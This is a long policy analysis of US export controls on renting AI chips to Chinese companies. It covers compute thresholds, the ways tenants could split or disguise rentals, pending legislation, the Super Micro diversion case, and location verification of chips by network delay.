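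In 90 days, the tenant could do about 70% of the computation needed to train DeepSeek's V3, which was among the best open models when it came out in December 2024. DeepSeek reports that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and that the model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. A standard estimate is six operations per token for each weight in use, which gives a total of about 3.3 × 10^24 operations (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion).

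DeepSeek's own count of chip time gives a slightly lower result. The company reported using 2.788 million hours on H800s, which have essentially the same arithmetic speed as H100s. In 90 days, 757 H100s would provide 1.64 million hours, or 59% of that total, and they would need about 153 days for the whole run. The two estimates differ mainly because DeepSeek's chips achieved less than 40% of their 16-bit speed.

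A tenant below the threshold could therefore train a model like V3 in about five months, if its engineers were as good as DeepSeek's and succeeded on the first attempt. It could not realistically train a frontier model, because a run of 10^26 operations, the size at which the 2023 executive order required a report, would take more than ten years.

Running a model is easier than training one. At 8 bits per weight, V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one server with eight B200s. A tenant could run 41 copies, enough for a sizeable commercial service, without the data centre needing a licence. BIS says it wants to prevent both training and running advanced models, but a limit of this size restricts training much more.

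The table compares the known rentals with the threshold. It counts every Blackwell chip as a B200, which probably understates the GB300's performance. The last column assumes that a chip's training speed is proportional to its TPP.

| Rental | Chips | Combined TPP | Multiple of threshold | Time to repeat V3's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest without a licence | 333 B200s | 12 million | 1.0 | 153 days |
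| INF Tech, Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwells | 83 million | 6.9 | 22 days |
| ByteDance, Norway | 2,304 B200s | 83 million | 6.9 | 22 days |
| Tencent, Indonesia (planned) | About 6,000 GB300s | 216 million | 18 | 9 days |
| Tencent, Japanese provider | 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 | 3 days |

All four rentals are far above the threshold, so its exact level matters little for them. Tencent's 15,000 B200s could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 86 days at 40% of full speed, if they worked as a single cluster.

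Tan argues that INF Tech's chips were enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That is fair when they are compared with the largest clusters. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells are equivalent to about 5,200 H100s, while the xAI data centres that Anthropic agreed to rent have the equivalent of about 300,000. But INF Tech's chips could still have trained a model like V3 from scratch in about three weeks. Whether a rental of that size is a threat depends on whether BIS is worried about the most capable models or about any capable model in the wrong hands.

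### One operator's decision

Suppose a Finnish cloud company has a data centre in Finland and another in Sweden. It has four large tenants.

| Tenant | Site | Chips | TPP | Restricted company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki university | Finland | 400 H100s | 6.3 million | No |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen games company | Finland | 200 B200s | 7.2 million | Yes, through its parent |
| Dubai reseller that serves a Beijing start-up | Sweden | 150 B200s | 5.4 million | The start-up is |
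| Shanghai online shop, for product recommendations | Sweden | 300 H100s | 4.7 million | Yes |

The operator first works out who its tenants are. It can exclude the university, but it has to trace the Singapore company to its parent and ask the reseller who is using the chips. If it checked only the names on its contracts, it would find just one restricted company, the online shop.

It then looks at what the tenants do. If the Shanghai company uses its chips only to recommend products, the exemption should apply and the operator can leave out 4.7 million TPP. The operator needs evidence of that use, because the exemption depends on how the chips are used, not on the kind of company.

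Whether the operator needs a licence now depends on how its sites are connected. If they run separately, the Finnish site provides 7.2 million TPP to restricted companies and the Swedish site 5.4 million, both below the threshold. If the operator moves work between them and keeps copies of the same data at both, the sites are linked, and their total of 12.6 million TPP exceeds the threshold by 600,000, or 17 B200s.

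If the sites are linked, the operator has three realistic choices:

- **Rent out less.** Taking back three eight-chip servers would bring the total down to 11.7 million TPP. This is cheap, but it leaves almost no room for growth. If BIS rejected the claim about product recommendations, the total would rise to 16.5 million and the operator would need a licence after all.
- **Separate the sites.** The operator would have to stop sharing work and data between them, at least for its restricted tenants. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider whether to separate these tenants from the others. A shared billing system alone should not link the sites, because it does not share computing power.
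- **Apply for a licence.** This makes most sense if the tenants want to expand. The operator can improve its chances by offering a fixed limit on each tenant, a ban on subletting and records that BIS can inspect.

The operator's suppliers may make the decision for it. Even before the rule, Nvidia was telling its data-centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to a *Financial Times* report described in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). After the rule took effect, sellers of Nvidia's chips told specialist cloud providers that they would get no chips if any of their capacity went to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report cited in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

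The sellers' policy of refusing every provider with a Chinese tenant is far stricter than the law, which allows 333 B200s without a licence. But it is rational for them, because a seller cannot easily check how many chips a customer's tenants use and could face penalties if the customer goes over the limit.

At an assumed rent of $4 an hour, the 350 B200s that the Finnish company rents to Chinese users bring in at most $12.3 million a year. If it plans to spend $100 million on new chips, it will probably give up the Chinese tenants, even though it could serve them lawfully.

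Other providers seem to be reaching the same conclusion. Stan (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* that rental prices for the B300, a newer Blackwell chip, have fallen and that Asian data centres are looking for American customers. The fall could reflect a sudden loss of Chinese demand, but a few days of prices are not enough to separate the rule's effect from that of new supply.

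### Splitting the work between providers

A Chinese company can stay below the threshold by renting from several unconnected providers. Forty-six providers with 333 B200s each could together supply more chips than Tencent's deal in Japan, and none would need a licence for the rental. Tan warns that customers could also use shell companies to hide who they are and private networks to hide where they are connecting from.

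This works well for running a finished model, because each provider can host its own copies and the copies do not need to communicate. It also suits the stage of training in which a model generates many trial answers.

Training from scratch is harder to divide among sites, because the chips must keep combining their updates to the model. Suppose a company trains a model like V3 on ten sites, each just below the threshold. With the batch size that DeepSeek used for most of V3's training, each site would finish its share of a training step in about five seconds. It would then have to send an update for all 671 billion weights, which is 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits per weight. Sending this over a 100-gigabit-per-second link would take about 107 seconds, so the chips would be idle more than 95% of the time.

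Engineers can reduce the delay by having the sites exchange updates less often. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges. With an exchange every 500 steps, each site in the example would train for about 39 minutes and then send its update in less than two. The researchers tested the method on models far smaller than V3, and it may work less well at V3's size. Still, the threshold would give less protection if such methods became routine.

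The clause on linked data centres might cover sites that a customer connects for one training run. But each provider would be unaware of the other nine sites, so it would have no reason to apply for a licence. Only the customer would know the whole arrangement, and a customer in China has little reason to tell BIS. To detect the arrangement, BIS would need to compare the customer lists of many providers, and the threshold alone gives it no way to do that.

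### Telling a recommender from another model

The exemption for recommender systems is sensible because it lets providers keep business that poses no obvious military threat. ByteDance and the large Chinese online shops need huge amounts of computing power to choose videos, products and advertisements. But the same companies also train language models and can use the same chips for both.

Older recommenders look different from language models when they run, because they spend much of their time looking up the lists of numbers they store in memory for every user and product. Many newer ones use the transformer, the design behind most language models, and treat a person's past clicks as a sequence, much like the words in a sentence. An operator that sees only electricity use and network traffic would find it difficult to tell these newer recommenders from language models.

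Tan notes that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor their customers' work, partly to protect privacy, although they are technically able to. They are likely to rely on a statement from the customer instead.

Suppose a tenant has 2,304 B200s and declares that 1,971 of them run recommendation systems. The remaining 333 are below the threshold, so by this count the operator needs no licence. If the tenant secretly used the declared chips to train a language model for eight hours a day, it would gain the equivalent of 657 more B200s running full-time, about twice the permitted amount.

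BIS could make the exemption safer by limiting it to chips that a tenant uses only for the exempt purpose, and by requiring operators to keep records of the programs that run on them. Random inspections by an independent auditor would reveal less commercial information than constant monitoring. These measures would raise the operator's costs, but an operator that wants to provide thousands of chips without a licence can reasonably bear them.

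### The dispute over past rentals

The BIS rule changes the law for future rentals. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS also uses the rule to make "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served restricted companies. These assertions matter because a company can face penalties for an old violation even if it complies with the new rule.

Providers have a strong defence. BIS stated in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power was not subject to the EAR, and providers were entitled to rely on that. Tan called the rentals "perfectly legal" in May 2026, and the *Financial Times* reported that ByteDance's arrangement in Norway was also legal, according to Dina.

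In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying chips to a foreign cloud provider could require a licence if the supplier knew that the provider would train models for a Chinese company to use in weapons or military intelligence. The headquarters rule might also apply if a provider bought chips to one Chinese company's specifications and gave that company sole control of them for years. BIS could argue that the tenant was the chips' real end user and the provider only their nominal owner. That argument would be much weaker if the provider rented the same servers to many customers.

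The uncertainty could discourage operators from complying. To get a licence for an existing rental, an operator has to tell BIS who the tenant is, how many chips it uses and when the rental began. If BIS believes that the rental was already illegal, the operator is also giving it evidence of a violation. BIS could remove this risk by promising not to penalise past rentals that were consistent with its two opinions, as long as the operator describes the rentals fully and truthfully.

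### A rule that BIS did not write

As BIS announced, officials at the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president, wrote the rule. Agencies often comment on one another's rules, but the responsible agency normally drafts them. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

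The rule's unusual origin probably does not make it invalid. BIS issued it under the Commerce Department's authority, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts export control rules from most of the procedures and court review that apply to other regulations. A company would therefore have difficulty bringing a legal challenge based on who drafted the rule.

The practical problems are more serious. BIS staff must explain terms they did not choose, such as "linked data centres", to companies that need answers before February. Staff may also disagree with the policy. In the months before the rule, BIS approved more than 879,000 AI chips for China, which suggests a more permissive view of Chinese access than the one behind the new control.

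Case-by-case review gives BIS much of the power to decide how strict the rule will be. The bureau could approve most rentals with light conditions or delay decisions until the tenants leave. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can object to an approval, but Treasury, which helped write the rule, has no regular vote on licence applications.

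## Deciding whether to restrict rentals inside the United States

If ByteDance wants to rent 1,000 B200s, the chips now need a licence from BIS when they are in Norway but not when they are in Virginia. Since 2024, Congress has been considering whether to give BIS authority over rentals inside the United States.

### Why the chip rules do not apply

BIS does not treat renting out a chip as an export, so it controls rentals from overseas data centres by licensing the export of chips to those data centres. A B200 that Amazon buys for a data centre in Virginia never leaves the United States, so BIS has no export to license, even if Amazon rents the chip to a customer in Beijing.

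The headquarters test has the same limit. Tan notes that BIS's authority over exports does not extend to sales to companies operating in the United States, even subsidiaries of foreign companies. A Shanghai company's Californian subsidiary can therefore buy B200s, install them in California and let engineers in Shanghai use them. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) confirms that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

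Some narrower laws do apply. American companies may not serve anyone on the Treasury's main sanctions list, and the EAR forbid Americans to knowingly support certain foreign weapons and military-intelligence work, even if they export nothing. A cloud provider would break the law if it knowingly rented chips to a Chinese missile programme, but not if it made an ordinary commercial rental to ByteDance.

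### How much Chinese companies rent in the United States

The Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative, estimated in December 2026 that about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from data centres in the United States (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). ByteDance accounts for most of that access. The Center estimates that the company will be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from American cloud providers by the end of 2026.

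The Center based the American share largely on ByteDance, for which it gives a range of 10,000 to 200,000 chips, so the 13% is just as uncertain. If ByteDance were the only Chinese customer in the United States and its 60,000 chips were 13% of the total, Chinese companies would be renting about 400,000 chips elsewhere. With that number fixed, the American share would be about 2% if ByteDance had 10,000 chips and 33% if it had 200,000.

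Even at the central estimate of 60,000, the chips have a combined TPP of 2.16 billion if counted as B200s, 180 times what a foreign data centre can provide to restricted companies without a licence. Working as one cluster at 40% of full speed, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about three weeks. But ByteDance may not be using them to train models. Rogelberg points out that it still owns 19.9% of TikTok's American business, so it may be using some of the chips to choose videos for American users.

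One spending forecast suggests a larger market. According to Rogelberg, SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published *No Red Flags*, forecasts that Chinese investment in American data-centre computing will reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026. At an assumed $4 an hour per chip, renting 60,000 B200s would cost $2.1 billion a year, and renting 200,000 would cost $7 billion. Either the forecast includes construction and contracts lasting several years, or the Center's estimate is much too low.

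In an earlier paper, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) used Epoch AI's data on chip sales to estimate the most that Chinese companies could be renting worldwide. King started with the equivalent of about 20 million H100s sold since 2022. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips left 16 million, removing the chips that American frontier developers use left about 11 million, and sorting through the smaller buyers left about 9 million.

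That upper limit measures how many chips are for rent. For a lower limit, King used journalists' reports of actual Chinese rentals and got the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which King thinks is close to the truth if the reports are accurate. King also cites analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk, who ran a simulation with many random values for the uncertain inputs and got about 1 million.

The Center's figures imply a similar total. If 60,000 top Blackwell chips are at most 13% of China's remote access, the total is at least 460,000 such chips, or roughly 1.05 million H100s by TPP. The estimates may agree partly because they rely on the same press reports. The Center's figure for ByteDance is also for a later date than King's data. All three estimates could miss a large rental that no journalist has found.

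### The Remote Access Security Act

The *Remote Access Security Act* would let BIS require licences for rentals directly, wherever the chips are. The text that the U.S. House of Representatives passed adds remote access to the list of activities that the government can control under the Export Control Reform Act. Tan describes the bill as redefining exports to include remote access, but the House text does not change the definition of an export.

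The definition covers a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction, over a network, from somewhere other than the item's location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that items under US jurisdiction include everything in the United States, American goods abroad and many foreign-made chips. A B200 would therefore be under US jurisdiction whether it was in Virginia or Norway.

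The bill would not itself restrict any rental. BIS would have to write rules on which items, customers and uses need a licence. It would also have to keep two congressional committees informed about the risk, the method and the economic effects, but would not need their approval. BIS could limit the rules to large clusters of AI chips or extend them to other technology.

The bill's text refers to "a foreign person" and names no country, so BIS could use it to license a German company's rentals. Representative Michael Baumgartner, one of the bill's sponsors, described it more narrowly in the House debate, saying that it covered foreign persons from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau (*Remote Access Security Act*, Congressional Record, 2026).

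The bill extends the existing penalties for export violations to remote access. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or a few hundred thousand dollars, whichever is higher. A provider that rented out 1,000 B200s for a year at $4 an hour each without a required licence would have a $35 million contract and could owe $70 million in civil penalties. BIS could also ban the provider from giving foreign customers remote access to controlled chips, which might cost it more than the fine.

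The House first passed a version of the bill in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced it in April 2025. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 51 votes to 0, and the House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 to 22.

Republican Senator Dave McCormick and Democratic Senator Ron Wyden had introduced a companion bill in December 2025. According to Latham & Watkins, the Senate version mentions training AI models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations or surveillance that undermines human rights. The bill was waiting for action by the Senate Banking Committee in March 2026, and on 4 December Nanos and colleagues still listed the Act among legislation to come. It will lapse if the two chambers have not agreed on one text by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

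### The 2024 proposal to identify foreign customers

A licence requirement for rentals works only if cloud providers know who their customers are. In January 2024, BIS proposed rules that would have required American providers to identify their customers but would not have restricted most rentals.

Each provider would have needed a written programme for identifying foreign customers. The provider would have collected a customer's name, address, contact details, means of payment and IP addresses, and established who ultimately owned or controlled the customer. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to do the same.

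Providers would also have had to report to the Commerce Department when a foreign customer's work could train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The provisional threshold for such models was 10^26 operations, taken from the October 2023 executive order. The department could also have banned or limited accounts for particular foreign customers or countries involved in malicious cyber activity.

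The public could comment until the end of April 2024, but BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked the 2023 order, which was the basis for the reports on AI training. The customer checks were based on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, so the administration could have continued with them. It seems not to have done so by May 2026, when King wrote that, as far as King knew, providers did not tell the government how much computing power Chinese customers used.

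In June 2026 two House members introduced a weaker measure, the Cloud Security Act. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) explains that the bill would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. This could help a provider that wants to report a customer but fears breaking privacy law. It would do little about a provider that never checks for misuse, or that stays silent to keep the customer's business.

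### Consistency with the chip controls

In the House debate, Representative Bill Huizenga summed up the case for the Remote Access Security Act as "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave this argument some support on 3 December 2026, when he told the Senate Banking Committee that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. But Huang was defending remote access, which he called "a feature of the last policy".

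Huang is right about training a model. The chips ByteDance is estimated to rent in the United States have nearly four-fifths of the combined TPP of all the chips BIS had approved it to buy by May, if the AMD chips were MI325Xs. BIS reviewed those purchases and limited the number of chips, but nobody reviewed the rentals.

Owning a chip gives a company some advantages over renting one. Tan notes that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions need chips on site. An owner can also resell a chip or keep using it after relations with the United States break down. These differences justify easier terms for renting, but they are the same in Norway and Virginia, so they don't explain why only the Norwegian rental needs a licence.

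### Whether overseas limits will move customers to America

Tan warned in May 2026, six months before BIS's overseas rule, that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead. Distance matters little, because a training run doesn't need a fast connection to the engineers who start it.

If a quarter of the roughly 400,000 chips in the earlier calculation moved to American data centres, the number there would rise from 60,000 to 160,000, or 35% of the total. The overseas rule would then have changed where Chinese companies train a large part of their models without reducing how much they train.

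Chinese companies have had reason to avoid American data centres, since US agencies can gather intelligence more easily at home. Rogelberg calls renting in the United States the smallest of the routes open to them. But that was when they could rent almost anywhere without a licence. Konstantin Pilz, a co-author of the Center's report, told Rogelberg that American data centres appeal to Chinese companies because they offer a predictable way to use the chips. American operators may still turn them away because they lack space or expect Congress to act. The overseas rule was less than a month old when the Center reported, so it was too soon to tell whether customers were moving to American data centres.

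If Chinese companies moved their rentals to data centres in the United States, the US would gain some control over them. US authorities can inspect a chip in Virginia more easily than one abroad, and American courts can enforce an order to disconnect its user. An official whose main worry is smuggling might prefer Chinese companies to rent there. The move is a problem mainly for those who want to limit how much computing power Chinese developers have, wherever it is.

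### What American agencies could learn

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners outside the country. Tan thinks Congress should consider the value of this intelligence before it restricts rentals.

But Chinese companies know about the law too. They can run routine work in the United States and keep sensitive projects elsewhere, which would give the agencies a misleading picture. They can also encrypt more of what they do. Since the H100, Nvidia's data-centre chips have had a mode called confidential computing, which is designed to stop even the provider from reading a customer's data while the chip processes it.

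A provider knows from its billing records how many chips a customer rents and for how long, without reading the customer's data. An analyst can use this to calculate the largest model the customer could have trained. The government could get these figures by requiring providers to report large foreign rentals, much as BIS proposed in 2024. If the government allows the rentals in order to gather intelligence, it makes little sense to leave them unreported.

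### Keeping the power to cut access off

Another argument for waiting is that the United States could cut off the rentals later, when doing so would matter more. Chinese companies that rely on American data centres would lose capacity at once and might need years to replace it. Tan cautions that ending the rentals early could push China to develop its own chips faster.

The US government's threat to end a rental weakens the longer it waits, because the tenant keeps the models it has already trained. In a year, 60,000 B200s could complete about 17 training runs of 10^26 operations. If the government then ended the rental, ByteDance would still have the finished models and could run them on other chips. A sudden cut-off would do more damage to a service that needs thousands of American chips every day to answer its users.

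BIS also can't threaten to restrict domestic rentals while it lacks the power to do so. Under present law, the government would need some other authority, such as the president's emergency economic powers, to stop an ordinary commercial rental in Virginia. Tan suggests that the Remote Access Security Act could be useful in negotiations even if BIS never issued a rule under it. Keeping the threat in reserve is therefore a reason to pass the Act, though not to use it immediately.

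Negotiators may also have a reason to restrict rentals now. Tan argues that American permission to buy chips would be worth more to China if its companies could not get comparable computing power another way. As long as ByteDance can rent Blackwell chips, permission to buy the older H200 is a smaller concession.

### Lost revenue

At $4 an hour, ending ByteDance's estimated rentals would cost American cloud providers up to $2.1 billion a year in sales, or between $350 million and $7 billion across the Center's range for the number of chips. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because developers in the United States are short of chips and could rent many of those ByteDance gave up. A provider that had built a site for one Chinese customer would have more trouble replacing that customer.

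A broad rule could cost American cloud providers much more than the loss of their Chinese business. The House bill covers every foreign person, and providers would have to check large numbers of customers to find the few that need a licence. A Brazilian bank might choose a non-American cloud to avoid the paperwork, or because it feared that BIS would restrict Brazil next. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* argues that the bill would probably also limit AI innovation in the United States. BIS could limit these effects by making clear from the start that a rule applied only to restricted companies renting large numbers of advanced chips.

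### Separating model training from ordinary cloud use

Chinese companies use American clouds to store files, run websites and stream video, and few supporters of the Act want to stop that. Tan warns that a rule based on what customers do would leave it to providers to distinguish harmless commercial work from training runs.

A rule based on the type and number of chips would avoid most of this work, because websites and file storage run on ordinary processors and a provider already knows which chips each customer is paying for. If Congress passed the House bill, BIS could use it to apply the overseas limit of 12 million TPP to each restricted company's rentals in the United States.

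| Customer | Rental | TPP of AI chips | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen retailer | Ordinary servers for its website | None | No |
| Hangzhou start-up | 64 B200s to run a chatbot | 2.3 million | No |
| Beijing developer | 4,000 B200s to train a language model | 144 million | Yes |
| Its Delaware subsidiary, with engineers in Beijing | 4,000 B200s to train a language model | 144 million | Yes, if BIS looks at who uses the chips |
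| Its Delaware subsidiary, with American engineers in California | 4,000 B200s to train a language model | 144 million | Probably not |

The provider can decide the first three cases from its own bills and the customer's identity. It doesn't need to read anyone's data.

Rentals by a restricted company's American subsidiary are harder to control. A company incorporated in Delaware normally counts as a US person, even if its parent is in Beijing. The bill covers access by foreign persons, so a rule could reach engineers who log in from Beijing, but the provider would have to find out where they were logging in from. If American engineers trained the model in California, no foreign person would have used the chips remotely. The engineers could then send the finished weights to Beijing, normally without a licence, because BIS rescinded its control on model weights in November 2026. To close this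 route, Congress would have to cover rentals by American subsidiaries of restricted companies, or BIS would have to control the weights again.

A limit based on chip numbers also cannot distinguish training a model from running one. A company that rents 4,000 B200s to answer users' questions would need a licence, and so would a company that rents them to train a new model. BIS could ask about the purpose when it reviews the application. Providers would then need to monitor only the few customers whose licences depended on the answer.

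## Checking customers and chips, and acting on diversion

BIS licenses a chip for a stated buyer, place and use. Diversion occurs when the chip goes to a user or country that BIS did not approve. Sellers can look for warning signs before they ship, inspectors can visit afterwards, and cloud providers can watch how much computing power their customers use.

### Before the sale

Sellers and cloud providers use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who a customer is and who owns it. Banks have long done the same to detect money laundering. A seller of AI chips starts with the buyer's registration papers, address and directors, and checks the names against the Entity List and other US lists. It then traces ownership up to the ultimate parent, as the headquarters rule requires.

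A complete ownership chart may not identify the real customer, because a trading company can truthfully name its sole owner while buying servers for someone else. The seller should therefore also ask who is paying, who will run the servers and where.

An exporter that notices a suspicious fact about a sale, which BIS calls a red flag, must ask about the end use, end user and destination. If the answers don't resolve the suspicion, BIS expects the exporter to ask for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence. In guidance from May 2025, BIS told exporters to be wary of a data centre that cannot show it has the power, cooling and space for the chips it has ordered.

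This last check is useful because a site's power supply is hard to fake. Suppose a Thai company orders 1,000 servers with eight B200s each for a site with a 10-megawatt grid connection. Each server draws up to 14.3 kilowatts, and cooling and other equipment add perhaps 30%, so the order needs about 18.6 megawatts. The site can run only 537 of the servers, which leaves 463 servers, with about 3,700 chips, that it can't power.

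The company may have an innocent explanation, such as a second building opening next year, and the seller can ask for the construction permit and the electricity contract. But the company could also order 500 servers from each of two manufacturers. Each order would fit the site, and only someone who sees both could add them up. Since November 2026 BIS has been able to add up orders from buyers in Thailand and the other four newly covered countries, because every such sale now needs a licence or, for American companies, a report.

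### Reports and inspections after the sale

A licence can require the buyer to confirm delivery and report regularly on where the chips are. These reports cost little, but a buyer that has diverted chips has a reason to falsify them. They are more useful when BIS checks them against records that others keep, such as the manufacturer's serial numbers, customs declarations and electricity bills.

BIS officers also visit buyers, either before a licence decision or after delivery, if the host government allows it. They can check a sample instead of every server. If a tenth of the servers are missing, an officer who asks to see 30 of them, picked at random by serial number, has a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. The officer has to choose the sample, because if the buyer chooses it, the visit proves only that the buyer has 30 servers.

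The officer also needs to see the server switched on and check the chips' identities electronically. A prosecution in New York has shown why looking at the server isn't enough.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. They were Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member of an American server manufacturer, Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, an outside broker. The indictment doesn't name the manufacturer, but press reports identify it as Super Micro Computer. The following account consists of allegations from *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York.

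Prosecutors say that the defendants had a company in South-East Asia order servers as if for its own use. It bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. Many of these went to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of April and May 2025. False documents allegedly led the manufacturer's compliance staff to believe that the company was the end user.

In August 2025 the manufacturer audited the company's stock. According to the indictment, the auditors saw thousands of non-working replicas in a rented warehouse, while the real servers were already in China. The conspirators allegedly prepared some of these replicas for an inspection by the Commerce Department.

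Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges. Liaw is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive.

If the allegations are true, checking the buyer's electricity use would have worked better than the audit. At an assumed $400,000 each, $2.5 billion buys 6,250 servers, which would draw about 89 megawatts, or 116 with cooling. A buyer running that many servers would have had one of the larger data centres in the world, with far higher power bills than a warehouse full of boxes.

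The case also shows the weakness of leaving checks to the seller's own managers. Two of the three defendants worked for the manufacturer, and prosecutors say they helped deceive its compliance department. A compliance department needs direct contact with customers and the authority to stop an order that a senior executive wants to fill.

### Locating a chip by network delay

Location verification could show where a chip is without a visit. Brass and Aarne (2024), in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, recommended measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. This is more reliable than satellite positioning, which works badly inside buildings and uses signals that are easy to imitate.

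The check has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only this chip holds, and sends it back. Nvidia's data-centre chips have contained such keys since the H100.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the right chip answered, and notes the time between sending and receiving.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance the chip could be from it.

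Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so the maximum distance is:

**Maximum distance (km) = round-trip time (ms) × 100**

Suppose BIS has licensed a chip for Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a trusted server in Singapore, and the server measures a round trip of 8 milliseconds. If the signal travelled through optical fibre, the chip is at most 800 kilometres from the server. Even if part of the route used radio, which travels at about 300,000 kilometres a second, the limit would be 1,200 kilometres. The island of Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there.

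If the server measures 35 milliseconds instead, the chip could be up to 3,500 kilometres away, a range that includes Hong Kong and much of southern China. It could also be in Kuala Lumpur on a slow connection, so a long delay doesn't prove that a chip is far away. A short delay does prove that it is near, because an owner can add delay but can't remove it. No one can make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be near Singapore unless they have extracted its key.

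Indirect cable routes, delays in network equipment, and the time the chip takes to sign all make the calculated maximum distance too large. The verifier can reduce this error by repeating the measurement many times and keeping the shortest result, since congestion only lengthens the trip. It can also narrow down the chip's location by using servers in several cities, because the chip must be within the maximum distance calculated for each server.

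The method can usually tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which building it is in. Ruling out a country is harder near its border. Hanoi is roughly 150 kilometres from China, so a server in the city would have to measure a delay of less than 1.5 milliseconds to rule China out.

A hundred of the servers, at an assumed $20,000 each per year, would cost $2 million a year. Following up unanswered messages would cost more. If owners had 5 million chips in the scheme and half a per cent of them failed to answer in a given month because of repairs or network faults, the verifier would have 25,000 alarms to sort out. It could reduce that number by looking for whole servers or sites that stop answering, and by letting owners report repairs in advance.

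**Privacy and security.** The verifier can learn from regular answers how many chips an operator has, roughly where they are and when it expands, which are commercial secrets. Foreign customers also worry that a channel for checking location could be used to spy on them or switch off their chips. This worry has already affected trade. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches.

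A chip can prove its location without giving anyone the power to disable it, so both the law and the chip's design should keep the two functions separate. An independent body could run the servers and tell BIS only whether each chip has shown that it is in an approved region. Monthly checks would be enough to detect a missing shipment.

Location verification would have exposed the replicas in the warehouse, since a replica has no key to sign with. But it cannot show who is using a chip, so a B200 in Kuala Lumpur would pass the check every month even if a company in Beijing were renting it.

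### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act would make location verification compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version the same month. As introduced, the bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips have a location mechanism before they are exported. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was somewhere it should not be or that someone had tampered with it. The department would also study further security features. Like the Remote Access Security Act, the bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 if Congress has not passed it.

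A 180-day deadline is too short to redesign a chip but may be long enough to update its software, if the chip already has a key. The requirement would apply to new exports, so it would not affect chips already abroad unless their owners also installed the update.

In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had written software of this kind, an optional program for data-centre operators. It monitors their chips and can estimate which country the chips are in, partly from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia said the program would come first to Blackwell chips and could not switch a chip off.

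The program weakens the argument that location checks are impractical. But smugglers won't install it while it remains optional, though honest operators may. BIS could make installation a condition of licences without waiting for Congress, perhaps starting in the five newly covered countries. It should first pay outside experts to try to deceive the program.

### What a cloud provider can see during a rental

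*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues that cloud providers could act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, somewhat as banks do in financial regulation. It gives providers four roles: securing customers' work, keeping records, verifying what customers report, and enforcing rules by ending access. Providers already keep most of the necessary records because they need them to bill customers and keep their machines running.

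| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bills | Number and type of chips, and hours used | What the customer did with them |
| Accounts and logins | Who pays, and where users seem to be | Users behind a reseller or private network |
| Power and chip activity | Whether the chips work steadily or follow daily demand | Which model is running |
| Traffic between servers | Whether many chips are working on one job | The content of the job |

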